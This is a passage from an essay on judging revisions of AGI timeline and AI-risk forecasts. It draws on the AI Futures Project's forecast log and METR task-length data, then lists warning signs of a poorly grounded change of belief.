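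Readers have to judge a revision by the reasons for it, and some revisions were clearly based on new evidence. In July 2022 Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April 2026 reversal largely to METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but he shortened his estimate to four months because of new models. His forecast for the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

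Part of that change came about because Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle. He cut it from three years of human work to one after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. The faster rate alone would move the forecast from late 2029 to about late 2028, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. The group's model is more complicated than this rough calculation, but a reader who accepts METR's data and is less impressed by Opus 4.6 could reasonably accept about two-thirds of the revision.

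Other changes were in what the numbers meant. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast from 2027, but 2027 was the year the group had considered most likely when it started writing the scenario, and his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Some of the older entries are for different events, such as a "point of no return" or the automation of remote jobs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, without government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied the opposite, and its forecasters had not all made the same assumption. If someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 without intervention, and a 30% chance of being prevented from doing so by an intervention, their overall probability is 35%. The new dates were slightly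 earlier than April's, and the log doesn't show how much of the difference came from the new assumption.

Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident in August because three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. One extrapolated task length, another AI companies' revenue, and the third how much AI speeds up programmers. He called the agreement independent, but he had chosen the inputs to all three methods, partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher on one of the methods. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results while choosing most of the inputs. The methods' errors are therefore probably correlated, and their agreement should count for less than agreement among three forecasters working independently.

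The log also includes revisions made for weak or unclear reasons. Lifland's median fell by 12 years between July 2022 and January 2024, and he no longer remembers exactly why, though he mentions GPT-4. When it fell again in mid-2024, from 2038 to 2035, he thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views, reasoning that people drawn to AI safety tend to expect AGI early. Kokotajlo's median dropped from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. The log gives two dates for his joining, early and late 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so the log doesn't show whether his colleagues, inside information or a public event changed his mind.

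One reader told the AI Futures Project that they trusted it less after its forecast moved from 2027 to 2031. Another asked whether a further year of data should make the group less uncertain, and one of the authors replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow. That answer is right, and it is a reason not to lose trust in a forecaster over a single reversal. The group's 2026 reversal came after faster progress than it had expected, and it had said beforehand that it would revise in both directions.

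A forecaster who replaces a measure after an unwelcome result may be right about the measure, but should still record the miss. *AI 2027* had predicted how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and the survey that the group had chosen as its measure showed much less change than predicted. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem much more prominent. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader objected that this impression came from the kind of people who react to AI news, and said that they trusted the survey more. An author agreed that someone with no other information should trust the survey more.

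### Signs of a bad revision

A revision deserves suspicion when none of the reasons given for it is new. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 1% to 15% "because companies are racing" probably knew about the race already. People who say they had weighed an old fact badly should be able to say what the mistake was and whether they made it elsewhere. For example, someone who now gives more weight to failed predictions of doom should also give more weight to failed predictions that AI would never master some task.

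The timing of a change can also be informative. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 20% joins an AI company and is at 5% six months later, while a colleague leaves the same company for a safety organization and goes from 5% to 20%. Both have new information and new friends. Before moving, each could have asked themselves what they expected to believe a year later. If the researcher who joined the company expected to end up at 5% whatever its safety work was like, reaching 5% gives her no evidence about AI. If she wrote down that good monitoring would take her to 10% and poor monitoring to 30%, she can compare what she found with what she wrote, and she would need a further reason to be at 5%.

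Some people who leave a group build a new identity on having left. Skeptical audiences like to hear the story of a "former doomer", and worried audiences like to hear from a former skeptic who "finally saw the danger". Moving part of the way back would spoil either story. One way to check for this is to look at what the person has said since the change. Over a year or two of mixed news, someone who is still weighing evidence will usually report a few findings that favor their old view, even if their overall position stays the same. Someone who treats every incident at every company as confirming the new view has probably exchanged one fixed belief for another. A change of tone towards former colleagues is weaker evidence, because some people leave a group after being treated badly and may still be right about the risk.

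The last sign is that someone's estimate changed without changing any of their decisions. This can be harmless. In the discussion of the August update, Lifland said that if his median for AGI were ten days away and Kokotajlo's were one day away, they would still have much the same reasons for action. But suppose a donor has said that she gives half her income to AI safety only because she puts the risk above 10%. If she announces that her estimate has fallen to 2% and keeps giving the same amount for the same stated reason, she may not believe the new number. The same goes for an engineer who once said he would leave his job if his estimate reached 10%, now puts it at 15%, and has not looked at other jobs.
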